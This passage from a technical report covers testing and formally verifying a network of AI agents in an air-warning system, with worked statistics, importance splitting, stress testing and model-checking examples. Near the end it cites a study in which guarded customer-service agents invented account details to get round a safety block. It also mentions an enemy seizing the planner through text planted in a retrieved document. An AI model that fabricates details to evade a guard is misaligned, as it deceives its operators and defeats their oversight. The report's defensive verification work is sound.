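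These tests use the component headquarters intends to field, with its actual tools and instructions, so their results apply to that component more directly than those of any wargame. If the planner recommends interception twice as often under the stricter wording, the network's description should include the exact wording, and anyone who changes that wording should have to repeat the tests.

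## Searching for rare failures and counting the runs

A few dozen runs can show whether stricter wording makes the planner recommend interception more often, because interception is a common recommendation. But the target for the air-warning network allows a violation in at most one in 10,000 of the watches that include a withdrawal. A tester has to work out how many runs it would take to support a claim that the network meets this target, and whether a better search would reduce that number.

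### Counting clean runs

Suppose the true violation rate is exactly one in 10,000. Each run is then clean with probability 0.9999, and *n* independent runs are all clean with probability 0.9999ⁿ. The tester wants a network this bad to pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 clean runs are needed to claim with 95% confidence that a network fails in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. Dividing three by the claimed failure rate gives roughly this number because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence, so 10,000 clean runs show only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. A network with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 would produce 10,000 clean runs 37% of the time.

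At the invented prices used earlier, 30,000 watches would cost about $290,000 using the real language model throughout, or about $21,000 using it only near withdrawals.

This test often fails networks that meet the requirement. A network with half the permitted violation rate would complete 30,000 runs without a violation only 22% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a network needs a rate of about one violation in 285,000 runs. The tester can instead plan a longer test that allows one violation in 47,400 runs or two in 63,000.

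The tester must choose between these plans before starting. Someone who aims for 30,000 clean runs, but extends the test to 47,400 after one violation and to 63,000 after a second, gives the network three chances to pass. A network exactly at the limit would then pass 9% of the time instead of 5%. If engineers repair the fault after a violation, the count restarts at zero because the network has changed.

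### Repeated scenarios

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the tester writes 3,000 scenarios and runs each one ten times. If the results of two runs of the same scenario have correlation ρ, the average of *m* runs has variance

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of one result. The formula comes from adding *m* variances of σ² to *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ² and dividing by *m*². Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 30,000 runs are worth only about 5,500 independent ones. If all are clean, they rule out a rate above one in 1,800, not one in 10,000.

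A correlation of 0.5 could arise if one scenario in 5,000 is dangerous and the network fails half the time in a dangerous scenario. Ten runs of such a scenario would almost certainly reveal the fault. But there is a 55% chance that none of the tester's 3,000 scenarios is dangerous, and running the same scenarios more times would not lower it. In this example the runs are equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones, so the formula is a good approximation. Running 30,000 different scenarios once each avoids the problem, provided they aren't small variations on a few templates.

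The agents within one run don't count as separate trials either. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a language model a budget to discuss for 30 rounds. Before and after the discussion, they asked the agents the same ten unrelated personality questions. The answers shifted by about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the same briefing but no discussion. Agents that wrote on their own for just as long also shifted, though less, so discussion may explain only part of the change.

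Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group is one trial, however many agents it contains. In their data, counting the eight agents separately would have overstated the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. Similarly, a simulated week of 21 watches that share a running log should count as one trial. If the correlation between watches were 0.1, the 21 would provide only as much information as seven independent watches.

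### Telling a better network from a lucky one

Variation between runs also affects comparisons. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tested two ways for agents to share notes about failed attempts at customer-service tasks, and a version with no sharing. On the first attempt there were no notes yet, so all three versions should have performed alike. In one batch of 100 tasks, one sharing design beat the other by 18 percentage points, which looked statistically significant, but in a second batch it was three points behind.

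For the two most nearly identical versions, the gap was ten points in one batch and zero in the other. With both batches combined, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −2 to +12 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy listed ten published gains from coordination designs and found that seven were below 12 points. Richard and colleagues' statement that seven of ten designs claimed effects smaller than run-to-run variation comes from this comparison.

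That statement is stronger than the evidence. The ten gains come from eight papers, which used other models, tasks and measures, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison illustrative. They also found almost no gap on a set of 30 airline tasks. The 12 points are the upper end of an interval based on 200 pairs of runs, so a larger experiment could detect smaller effects. The result gives testers a good reason to measure the variation in their own network, but it doesn't justify dismissing the seven gains.

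Their paper also gives the number of tasks needed to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from a starting success rate of 50%:

| True improvement | Different tasks for each version | Same tasks for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 per version | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 per version | 249 |
| 20 points | 93 per version | 61 |

The customer-service benchmark has only 114 tasks, far too few to compare rare failures. To distinguish a wiring that fails once in 10,000 watches from one that fails twice, by the same standard, a tester would need about 235,000 watches of each. Comparing something that varies in every run, such as the time a withdrawal takes to reach the screens, is more practical, but the faster wiring may not be the one with fewer violations.

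Experimenters often run each configuration only ten times. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of programming agents, set a rule in advance for when ten runs were too few. The rule flagged 93 of 172 configurations, mostly because of variation in how the agents communicated. The study didn't add runs, because its main conclusions combined many configurations. It also measured drift between sessions, so a tester comparing two wirings should alternate between them in each session rather than test them on different days.

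### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking is a systematic way to do this counting. The tester supplies a precisely stated property, a monitor that checks whether each run satisfies it, and a rule for when to stop. Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* that the number of runs depends on the precision and confidence the tester wants, not on how many states the system can be in. This makes the method practical for networks far too large for exhaustive model checking. Their software adds runs in batches until the confidence interval is narrow enough, so a quantity that varies more gets more runs.

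For the withdrawal property, the monitor is a program that reads the log and checks whether a withdrawn track remains on any screen after 60 seconds. Its errors matter when violations are rare. If it raises a false alarm in one clean watch in 1,000, it will flag about 30 of 30,000 watches, few enough for a person to check. Missed violations are worse because nobody checks those watches. If the monitor misses one violation in five, a network with 1.25 violations per 10,000 watches will appear to meet the target.

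Testers can estimate the miss rate by inserting violations into clean logs. They should take particular care if a language model judges the text of the commander's summary. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that such a judge's verdict can change when someone rewords its instructions without changing their meaning.

#### A fixed number of runs

A common stopping rule uses the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound:

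*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

After *n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent runs, the measured rate is within ε of the true rate, except with probability at most δ. If the tester wants to know how often the planner finishes within 20 seconds, to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), *n* is 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 runs.

The bound is nearly useless for the violation target. To measure a rate near one in 10,000 to within half its value, ε must be 0.00005, which makes *n* 738 million. The number is so large because the bound holds for every possible rate, including 50%, where results vary most. A calculation that accounts for the low rate gives about 154,000 runs.

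#### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

In a sequential probability ratio test, the tester checks after every run whether to continue. The tester chooses an unacceptable violation rate, say one in 10,000 runs, and an acceptable one, say one in 50,000, and accepts a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other. A running score tracks how much better the acceptable rate explains the results than the unacceptable one. Each clean run adds 0.00008 and each violation subtracts 1.61. The network passes if the score reaches +2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94.

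A network with no violations passes after about 36,800 runs, and each violation adds about 20,100 more. Passing takes more runs than the fixed test, but bad networks fail much sooner. Two violations in the first 3,400 runs are enough to fail a network, and one that averages a violation per 1,000 watches has an 86% chance of failing by then.

Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, point out that the sequential test assumes the true rate doesn't lie between the two chosen rates. If it does, the test can take a long time and reach either conclusion. Their alternative starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it after each run. It needed fewer runs than the sequential test when they checked whether simulated robots on a grid would collide.

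They also found that the choice of prior made little difference to the time required, but it can make a large difference when violations are very rare. With a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, the tester still needs about 30,000 clean runs. A prior equivalent to 20,000 earlier clean runs cuts that to about 10,000. Officials who rely on the result should ask what justified that prior, especially if the 20,000 runs used an older language model.

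#### Contracts between systems

Mignogna, Mangeruca and colleagues (2013), in *SoS contract verification using statistical model checking*, applied the method to networks of independently managed systems. Their tools let an engineer write a contract, a requirement on the systems' behaviour, in structured English. The software translates the contract into temporal logic, connects a simulator to a statistical model checker, and stops each run once the run has satisfied or violated the contract. In their emergency service example, a contract might state that no ambulance runs out of fuel within a given time.

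They noted that components can join and leave during a run, which is also a difficulty in AI networks. A contract that names each ambulance breaks when a new one arrives, so they proposed contracts that cover every member of a class. A tester could similarly state the withdrawal property for every display in the network, including one that connects halfway through a watch.

The paper describes the tools but gives no results from a case study. Mignogna and colleagues also limited the approach to performance and non-critical requirements, partly because these need less statistical accuracy and therefore fewer runs. This excludes demanding requirements such as a limit of one violation in 10,000.

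#### Simulations with a language model

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulation containing a language model. They used Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated people move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. One of the roughly 320 people used a language model to decide which neighbours were similar, while the rest followed a fixed rule. The checker estimated the share of satisfied people at each of 60 steps.

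Both versions needed 20 simulations. The ordinary version took about two seconds in total. The version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, because each of its 1,220 calls to the model took about seven seconds. At that speed, 30,000 simulations would take one machine about five months. The language model made no statistically detectable difference to the results.

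This finding shows that the method works, but it isn't evidence that language models are harmless in a simulation. The target confidence interval was ten percentage points wide, while one person in 320 directly changes the share of satisfied people by only about 0.3 points. Twenty runs were enough because the simulation's average barely varies, but they would provide almost no information about a rare failure.

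The researchers also tested four sizes of the language model beforehand. The two smallest sometimes misclassified neighbours or never finished answering. The two larger models passed all 24 trials, which rules out only error rates above about 12% at 95% confidence. A network that relied on such a component would need many more trials, even to check for an error far more common than one in 10,000.

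### Covering pairs of settings

In ordinary sampling, most runs test typical conditions. A combinatorial design spreads a small number of runs across many combinations of settings. Ten factors with three settings each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, but only 405 pairs of settings, such as heavy jamming with 60 tracks. Each run covers 45 of those pairs, and about 15 well-chosen runs can cover all 405.

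The table shows the idea on a smaller scale. Four factors with three settings have 81 combinations, but these nine runs include every pair.

| Run | Jamming | Tracks | Weather | Planner's language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20 | Calm | A |
| 2 | None | 40 | Rain | C |
| 3 | None | 60 | High seas | B |
| 4 | Moderate | 20 | Rain | B |
| 5 | Moderate | 40 | High seas | A |
| 6 | Moderate | 60 | Calm | C |
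| 7 | Heavy | 20 | High seas | C |
| 8 | Heavy | 40 | Calm | B |
| 9 | Heavy | 60 | Rain | A |

Richard and colleagues suggest treating topology and coordination rules as factors of this kind. They also cite a warning that the number of required tests grows exponentially with the number of agents. That is true if testers want every combination, since adding a factor with three settings triples the total, but the number of runs needed to cover every pair of settings grows much more slowly.

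The method assumes that one or two settings are enough to trigger most faults. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this assumption for systems of agents, and there is reason to doubt it. The false track that persists after being withdrawn might appear only when jamming, heavy traffic and an unusually slow planner occur together. With ten factors of three settings each, 15 runs can include at most 56% of the possible three-setting combinations, so the design could easily miss such a fault.

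Conventional software usually fails every time it meets the conditions that trigger a fault, but a language model's output varies randomly, so it may fail in only one run in 20. The tester would then need 59 runs of each combination for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, which raises the total from 15 runs to 885. Even so, the method is a quick way to find common faults before starting a long count. It can't estimate the violation rate, because it gives unusual combinations as much weight as ordinary ones.

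### Making rare conditions more common

Suppose heavy jamming occurs in one watch in 100, and the network commits violations only during heavy jamming. If the violation rate under heavy jamming is below one in 100, the overall rate is below one in 10,000. The tester can show this with about 300 runs without a violation under heavy jamming, instead of 30,000 under the normal mix of conditions.

This is a simple form of importance sampling, which makes the rare event more frequent in the simulation and then weights the results to correct the estimate. In this example, the entire saving comes from assuming that violations never happen without heavy jamming. Checking that assumption by counting clean runs would again take about 30,000 runs. Engineers may have a good physical reason to expect a radio link to fail only under jamming, but they know much less about which conditions make a language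 model output a track it should have discarded.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting keeps the normal conditions but divides the path to a failure into stages. For the withdrawal property, the stages could be that a withdrawn track has stayed on a screen for 40, 50, 55 and 60 seconds. If about one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, the probability of a violation is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

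The tester starts with 1,000 ordinary watches. Suppose that in 104 of them a withdrawn track is still on a screen after 40 seconds. The simulator saves its complete state at that moment in each of the 104. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, about ten from each, with fresh random numbers. If the track is still on a screen at 50 seconds in 93 of these runs, at 55 seconds in 110 of the next 1,000, and at 60 seconds in 88 of the last 1,000, the estimated violation rate is 0.104 × 0.093 × 0.110 × 0.088, or about one in 10,700.

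If the runs in each stage are independent, the standard error is about 19% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 runs for the same precision. This method uses 4,000, most of which start partway through a watch. With only 4,000 ordinary watches, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no violations.

*Model Checking as Control* (2015) explains that the estimate varies least when runs are about equally likely to pass each stage. Suppose half the runs pass each of the first three stages but only 0.08% pass the last. The overall probability is still 0.0001, but the standard error rises to 112% of it, and in 45% of experiments no run passes every stage, so the estimate is zero.

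A failure in a command network may depend on unlikely timing, such as a message that arrives just too late. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) notes that earlier automatic methods for choosing stages were ineffective for such failures, and derives stages that take the system's timers into account. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) finds that efficiency still depends strongly on the thresholds.

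*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies splitting to communication networks and explains that, with ideal independent sampling, the estimate is correct on average. It can still be wrong in most experiments. Suppose half of the air-warning network's violations come from slow links and half from the planner ignoring a withdrawal. Slow links produce many near misses, but the planner either ignores a withdrawal or doesn't. In 95% of experiments, none of the first 1,000 watches would contain an ignored withdrawal, and the estimate would be about half the true rate. In the other 5%, one would appear and pass every later stage, making the estimate about ten times too high.

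Splitting also needs a simulator that can save its complete state and restart from it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes this as possible for most simulators of communication networks. For a network of AI systems, the saved state must also include the agents' memories, unfinished requests to the language model and any files the agents have changed. The restarted runs must differ from each other. If the tester has switched off the language model's randomness and little else varies, ten runs from one saved state may all end the same way and add hardly any information.

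Splitting may eventually work inside the language model, where a rare output can have gradual precursors even if the text does not. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a small model would produce a given word or word fragment, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used the model's internal activations to divide the path to that output into stages. Methods that instead searched for triggering inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero.

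The new method was more accurate than the best earlier one on two of the three models tested, and about equal on the third. But the earlier method tended to overestimate, so it did better under scoring that heavily penalised underestimates, which someone testing a weapon network might want. The models had at most four layers. The new method also needs access to a model's internal activations, which suppliers of commercial models usually don't provide, and it estimates the probability of a single output rather than of a harmful sequence of messages.

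### Adaptive stress testing

Splitting estimates how likely a failure is, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to reach one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft crews of possible collisions. They looked for likely sequences of events ending in a near mid-air collision and reported the results to the development team.

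A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the wind or the movements of other aircraft. At each step it chooses a disturbance, and the simulator advances and returns the probability of that disturbance. The algorithm's reward for the step is the logarithm of this probability, so it loses less by choosing likely disturbances. At the end of the run it receives a bonus if the system failed, or otherwise a penalty that grows with how far the run was from a failure. Over many runs, it learns which choices earn the most reward.

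In the air-warning network, the algorithm could control jamming, birds and message delays. Suppose it finds one violation that needs two events, each with a probability of 1%, and another that needs ten events, each with a probability of 30%. The first path has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (a total log probability of −9.2) and the second about 1 in 170,000 (−12.0), so the algorithm scores the first higher even though each of its events is less likely. The penalty could be the number of seconds by which the slowest withdrawal stayed within its limit, which would shrink as the algorithm got closer to a violation.

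The method doesn't require access to the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose state was hidden, so they let the algorithm choose random seeds instead of choosing the disturbances directly. They could return to any earlier point in a run by replaying the same seeds. The same approach would also help with components whose suppliers keep the code secret.

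They also developed a version that runs two systems in parallel and rewards the algorithm for finding a likely path on which one fails and the other does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was replacing. A headquarters that replaces its language model every month could use the same approach to look for situations that the old model handled correctly and the new one doesn't.

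Later work extended the method to driverless cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than the earlier tree search, and more efficiently. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds experts' knowledge of which situations are critical. For the air-warning network, an officer might tell the algorithm to concentrate on the minutes when one watch hands over to the next.

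A tester who applies the method to a network of language-model agents has to replay a hosted model's recorded responses, as well as the seeds, to return the model to an earlier point. The algorithm then searches for paths around one particular set of responses, so the tester should rerun any failure with newly generated responses.

The search also needs a probability for every disturbance. Weather records can supply these for storms, but nobody has comparable records of how often an enemy plants a misleading sentence in a document the planner retrieves. For deliberate attacks, it makes more sense to search for those that need the least access or effort, and to keep the results separate from those for natural disturbances.

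Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, searches of this kind generally can't prove that there are none. Finding a path to a failure doesn't give the violation rate either, because many other paths may lead to the same failure. If 200,000 paths do, each with a probability of about one in a billion, their combined probability is about one in 5,000, which exceeds the limit of one in 10,000.

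## Proving properties of the network

Stress testing can find failures but can't show that there are none, whereas a proof can, at least for a simplified model of the network. The most common method is *model checking*, in which a program explores every state the model can reach. The program either confirms that a property always holds or prints a sequence of events that breaks it.

### A stale summary

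In the air-warning network, a withdrawal passes through every component and may take 55 seconds to reach the screens. Suppose engineers add a direct link from fusion to the screens to remove withdrawn tracks sooner. The withdrawal still goes down the chain so that the other components drop the track, but it no longer triggers a new summary. Writing a summary can take 25 seconds, so a withdrawal may now reach the screens before a summary that was already being written.

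To check this design, the analyst models one track and one screen. Track 12 is false and already on the screen, and another summary that mentions it is on its way. Three events can happen: the summary arrives and displays the track, fusion sends a withdrawal of the track, and the withdrawal arrives and clears the screen. The withdrawal can't arrive before fusion sends it, but otherwise the events can happen in any order.

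Four yes-or-no facts define the model's state: whether fusion has withdrawn the track, whether the summary is on its way, whether the withdrawal is on its way, and whether the screen shows the track. The checker begins with the starting state, applies every event that could happen next, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It reaches seven of the 16 possible states.

| State | Track in fusion | On its way to the screen | Screen | Next state |
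|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active | Summary | Shows track 12 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | Active | Nothing | Shows track 12 | 4 |
| 3 | Withdrawn | Summary and withdrawal | Shows track 12 | 4 or 5 |
| 4 | Withdrawn | Withdrawal | Shows track 12 | 6 |
| 5 | Withdrawn | Summary | Clear | 7 |
| 6 | Withdrawn | Nothing | Clear | None |
| 7 | Withdrawn | Nothing | Shows track 12 | None |

The path 1, 3, 5, 7 breaks the withdrawal property. Fusion withdraws track 12, the withdrawal removes the track from the screen, and then the old summary arrives and puts it back. Nothing is left to remove it again, so the property fails whatever the time limit. The checker prints this path, called a counterexample, and engineers can replay it on the real software. The checker finds the path even if the timing is very unlikely, but it can't calculate how often the fault would occur.

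Adding version numbers fixes the design. Fusion gives track 12 a new number each time it changes the track, so the summary might be based on version 1 and the withdrawal might be version 2. The screen stores the highest version it has received for each track and ignores anything older. When the old summary arrives in state 5, the screen ignores it and the model moves to state 6. The checker now finds six states, which no longer include state 7.

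The repair depends on details that a programmer could easily get wrong. The screen must keep the version number after it removes the track, even if it restarts. Ordinary software should attach the numbers, because a language model might copy them incorrectly. If a summary covers five tracks and one is out of date, discarding the whole summary could hide a real aircraft. The formal model shows that the track eventually disappears for good if every message arrives, but proving the 60-second limit would require a model that includes time.

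Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes a fault called stale generation, in which one agent reads a shared value, another changes it while the first is still writing its output, and the first then acts on the old value. The fault can occur wherever agents share data, because a language model may take seconds or minutes to write its output. In Khan's example, an agent books a flight for 14 June although the trip moved to 21 June while it was drafting the booking. With two agents and one shared value, a model checker produced a counterexample five states long. In trials with GPT-4o, the fault occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three types of task. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to be extreme, so these figures don't show how common the fault is in practice.

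Khan proved that two remedies prevent it. The first is locking, which stops other agents from changing the data until the first agent has finished. This used up to 1.6 times as much text with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second is to check, just before an agent's output takes effect, whether anything the agent read has changed, and if so to make the agent start again. This added about 8% on one type of task and no clear increase on the others. Locking would be a poor choice for the air-warning network because fusion might have to wait 25 seconds for a summary before withdrawing a false track. With the second remedy, constant updates during a raid could prevent a summary from ever being finished.

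### State explosion

A checker can explore seven states instantly, but the number of states grows quickly with the size of the network. If each of the five components has 20 states, together they have 20⁵, or 3.2 million, joint states. Ten such components have 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. If we also count messages, and each of the eight links is either empty or carrying one of three possible messages, the five-component network has about 210 billion states.

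Khan's largest complete check covered 9.3 million states in 38 seconds, for two agents that shared one value and performed three operations in total. With three agents and more operations, the checker had covered more than 150 million states after ten minutes and had not finished. At the speed of the complete check, 3.2 million states would take 13 seconds, 210 billion would take ten days, and 10 trillion would take about 16 months. The checker must also store the states it has visited, so it may run out of memory first. Many combinations are usually unreachable, as nine of the 16 were in the stale-summary model, but this rarely offsets the growth in the total number of combinations.

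Published work on verifying language-model agents is still small in scale. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may need hundreds. The range comes from a single study cited in the review, so it is a rough guide, not a measured limit. Two of the 38 studies verified systems with several agents, and both merged the agents into a single state machine instead of modelling them as separate processes running at the same time. A later check of the review's search found 11 relevant studies that it had missed, so others may have verified systems with several agents too.

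Tools can check much larger networks when the workflow is fixed. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which checks the diagram of an agent workflow before anyone runs it. It handled diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, and 55% of the 18 workflows it checked broke a rule about human approval. AgentProof would suit the fixed chain of the air-warning network, but not a headquarters where an orchestrating agent decides during the run which agents to call.

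### Abstraction

The most direct way to reduce the number of states is to leave out details that don't affect the property. The planner may have 20 states, but the withdrawal property might depend only on whether it is idle, waiting for input, writing or sending. Reducing each of the five components from 20 states to four cuts the number of joint states from 3.2 million to 1,024.

A safe abstraction allows everything the detailed model can do, and possibly more. If a property holds in the abstract model, it must also hold in the detailed one. If it fails, the counterexample may be something only the abstract model can do. For example, version numbers can keep rising, so a model that includes the actual numbers may have infinitely many states. It is enough to record whether a message is older than the withdrawal. If the analyst leaves that out too, the checker will report that a stale summary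 can restore the track even in the repaired design. The analyst can see that this is false, put the missing fact back and run the check again. Software can automate this cycle for many kinds of program.

The dangerous mistake is to leave something the network can do out of the abstract model. If the real planner sometimes resends an old option after a timeout, but the abstract planner never does, the checker may confirm a property that the real network violates.

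### Contracts between components

The analyst can also avoid building the joint model by proving something about each component separately. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component guarantees, provided that its inputs meet certain conditions. For example, identification might guarantee to pass on every withdrawal within five seconds, provided that no more than ten messages are waiting. If every component on the original route meets such a contract, the total delay is at most 2 + 5 + 3 + 20 + 25 = 55 seconds, which is within the 60-second limit. The analyst has to check only 100 states, 20 for each of the five components, and that the contracts fit together.

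That last check can reveal faults that component tests miss. In the earlier case of the abandoned fighters, the planner depended on the steerable radar to keep following a track, but ranking did not guarantee this. Once the engineers write this dependence down as an assumption, they can see that no other contract supports it.

Loops require more care. Suppose ranking is guaranteed to keep the radar moving if fusion produces few false tracks, and fusion is guaranteed to produce few false tracks if the radar keeps moving. Both guarantees can be true while the radar is stuck and false tracks are multiplying, because neither condition is met. To rule this out, the analyst must show that both conditions hold at the start and that, if they have held so far, each will hold for one more step. In the earlier example, this proof would fail for fusion, because a brief search of rough water was enough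 to create new false tracks.

Contracts are attractive when policy calls for frequent replacement of components, because a new component that meets the old contract leaves the rest of the proof intact. There is little evidence yet that they work for networks of language-model agents, and Dantas and colleagues list them as a direction for research. The common standards for connecting agents don't supply contracts. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out that two widely used standards, MCP and A2A, specify how messages travel but not whether the outcome of an exchange is sound. The paper proposes software that checks each message against the rules of the exchange before delivering it. This is much easier than checking every possible state, but it covers only the messages that the agents actually send.

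### Proofs for any number of components

The number of components in a network can change during an operation, for example when a commander adds screens or a drone swarm loses members. *Parameterised verification* is the attempt to prove that a property holds for any number of components.

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can determine, for every design, whether a property holds in networks of every size. The problem is therefore called undecidable. For example, each component can act as one memory cell of a computer, so that a network of *n* components can run a program for as long as it needs no more than *n* cells. Proving that no network of this design, whatever its size, ever reaches the state "finished" would then prove that the program never finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it finishes.

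Many particular designs are still manageable. Fifty identical drones with five states each have about 10³⁵ joint states. When it doesn't matter which drone is in which state, the analyst can record only how many are in each, which leaves 316,251 combinations. Replacing the exact counts with "none", "one" and "two or more" reduces this to at most 243 and covers a swarm of any size. Because this is an abstraction, a counterexample found this way may not be possible in the real swarm. It also doesn't help with the five AI components of the air-warning network, which all do different jobs.

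The network's screens, however, are identical, and the version-number repair has a short proof for any number of them. The claim is that once a screen has stored the version number of a withdrawal, it doesn't show the withdrawn track. This is true at the start because no screen has stored the number. When the withdrawal arrives, the screen stores its number and removes the track, and it ignores any older summary that arrives later. Messages to other screens have no effect on this one. Since no event can make the claim false, it always holds. Mathematicians call such a claim an inductive invariant. Finding one can be hard, but a program can often check it quickly.

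Checking small networks is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Khan notes that a counterexample with two agents also works in a larger network, because the extra agents can stay idle. But finding no fault with two agents doesn't rule out one that needs three.

### Neural networks inside the loop

A trained ranking network has no written rules to model, but its calculations are exact mathematics. Many neural networks are built from units that output their input when it is positive (active) and zero otherwise (inactive). For any pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a set of linear equations. A solver can search these patterns for an input that leads to a forbidden output. Fifty units have about 10¹⁵ patterns, but a good solver can rule out most of them without checking each one.

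The ranking network needs to be checked over repeated steps, because it steers the radar that determines its next input. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a method for verifying systems of several neural agents that remember earlier inputs and only partly observe their environment. The method covers properties with a fixed time limit and properties with none. To find a violation that lasts for ever, it looks for a path into a repeating loop, such as a radar that switches between two sectors and never returns to the third. To prove that no violation exists, it looks for an invariant. It expresses both searches as constraints for a solver.

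Proving properties of the network is promising for a compact ranking or control network, but not for the planner. The paper *AgentVerify* (2026) describes direct verification of large neural networks as computationally intractable. Even if it were possible, the analyst would need to define exactly what makes a paragraph written by the planner dangerous.

### Treating the language model as arbitrary

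The analyst can assume that the language model might output anything and prove only that the software around it prevents the harm.

Suppose the planner must fill in a form for each option, giving an action from a fixed list, a track number and a version number. Ordinary software compares each form with fusion's current list and rejects it if the track has been withdrawn or has a newer version. The analyst then proves that no rejected option reaches the screens, whatever the planner writes on the form. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it still holds after headquarters installs a new one, whereas the tester would have to repeat the 30,000 simulated watches.

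In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used this approach to verify PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They worked in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represented the AI as a procedure with no code inside, so the proof had to cover every action the procedure could return. They wrote a simple model in which every permitted step obeys the safety policy, then proved that each step of their detailed model of PocketFlow matches one of those steps. By induction, no sequence of actions can break the policy. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) makes a similar assumption by treating the language model as an adversary. A proof of this kind therefore still holds if an enemy takes control of the planner with text planted in a document.

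The guarantee holds only if everything the AI affects passes through the verified software. In the air-warning network, the planner also writes to the running log. If the next watch's summary component reads a remark there about a withdrawn aircraft, the false track has bypassed the check. The operating system and hardware must also work correctly, because the proof does not cover them.

Moon and Varshney exclude properties that depend on the meaning of text, such as whether a statement is true. The software could therefore guarantee that a withdrawn track disappears from the map, but not that the accompanying sentences never refer to "one aircraft inbound". Engineers could fix this by using ordinary software to generate the sentences from fixed fields, but they would lose the flexibility that led them to use a language model.

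Blocking bad outputs doesn't produce good ones. If the software rejected every form, the safety proof would still hold, but the approver would see no options. Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer-service agents in which a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often invented account details to get round the block. Only this study measured the effect, and it used two fairly small models, but its results are a good reason to test whether a contained planner is still useful.

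*AgentVerify* also treats the language model as unpredictable and places it inside a state machine that represents the surrounding software. The state machine has about 120 states, and 23 templates express rules such as "only allowed tools run". In principle, a checker could explore every path through such a machine, but the paper's main result comes from recorded runs of 15 invented scenarios, in which the tool detected violations with 86.67% accuracy. Simple checks before and after each action scored 80%, which is one scenario fewer and not a statistically significant difference. The result measures how well the tool finds violations in logs and doesn't prove that an agent will avoid them in future runs.

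### Proofs are becoming cheaper

Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

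Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because, although a model may write a faulty step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that people can examine, so they don't have to trust the language model that wrote the proof. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) divides the work similarly. AI agents propose what each function should do and plan the checks, and a conventional model checker carries them out. The paper applies this method to operating-system and compiler code written by language models.

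According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the 123 libraries cover 239 small test programs, each of which feeds data into part of a library. For every input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. This is a far stronger guarantee than testing a few million random inputs would give. However, the proofs use a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and they don't show that a library gives the right answer.

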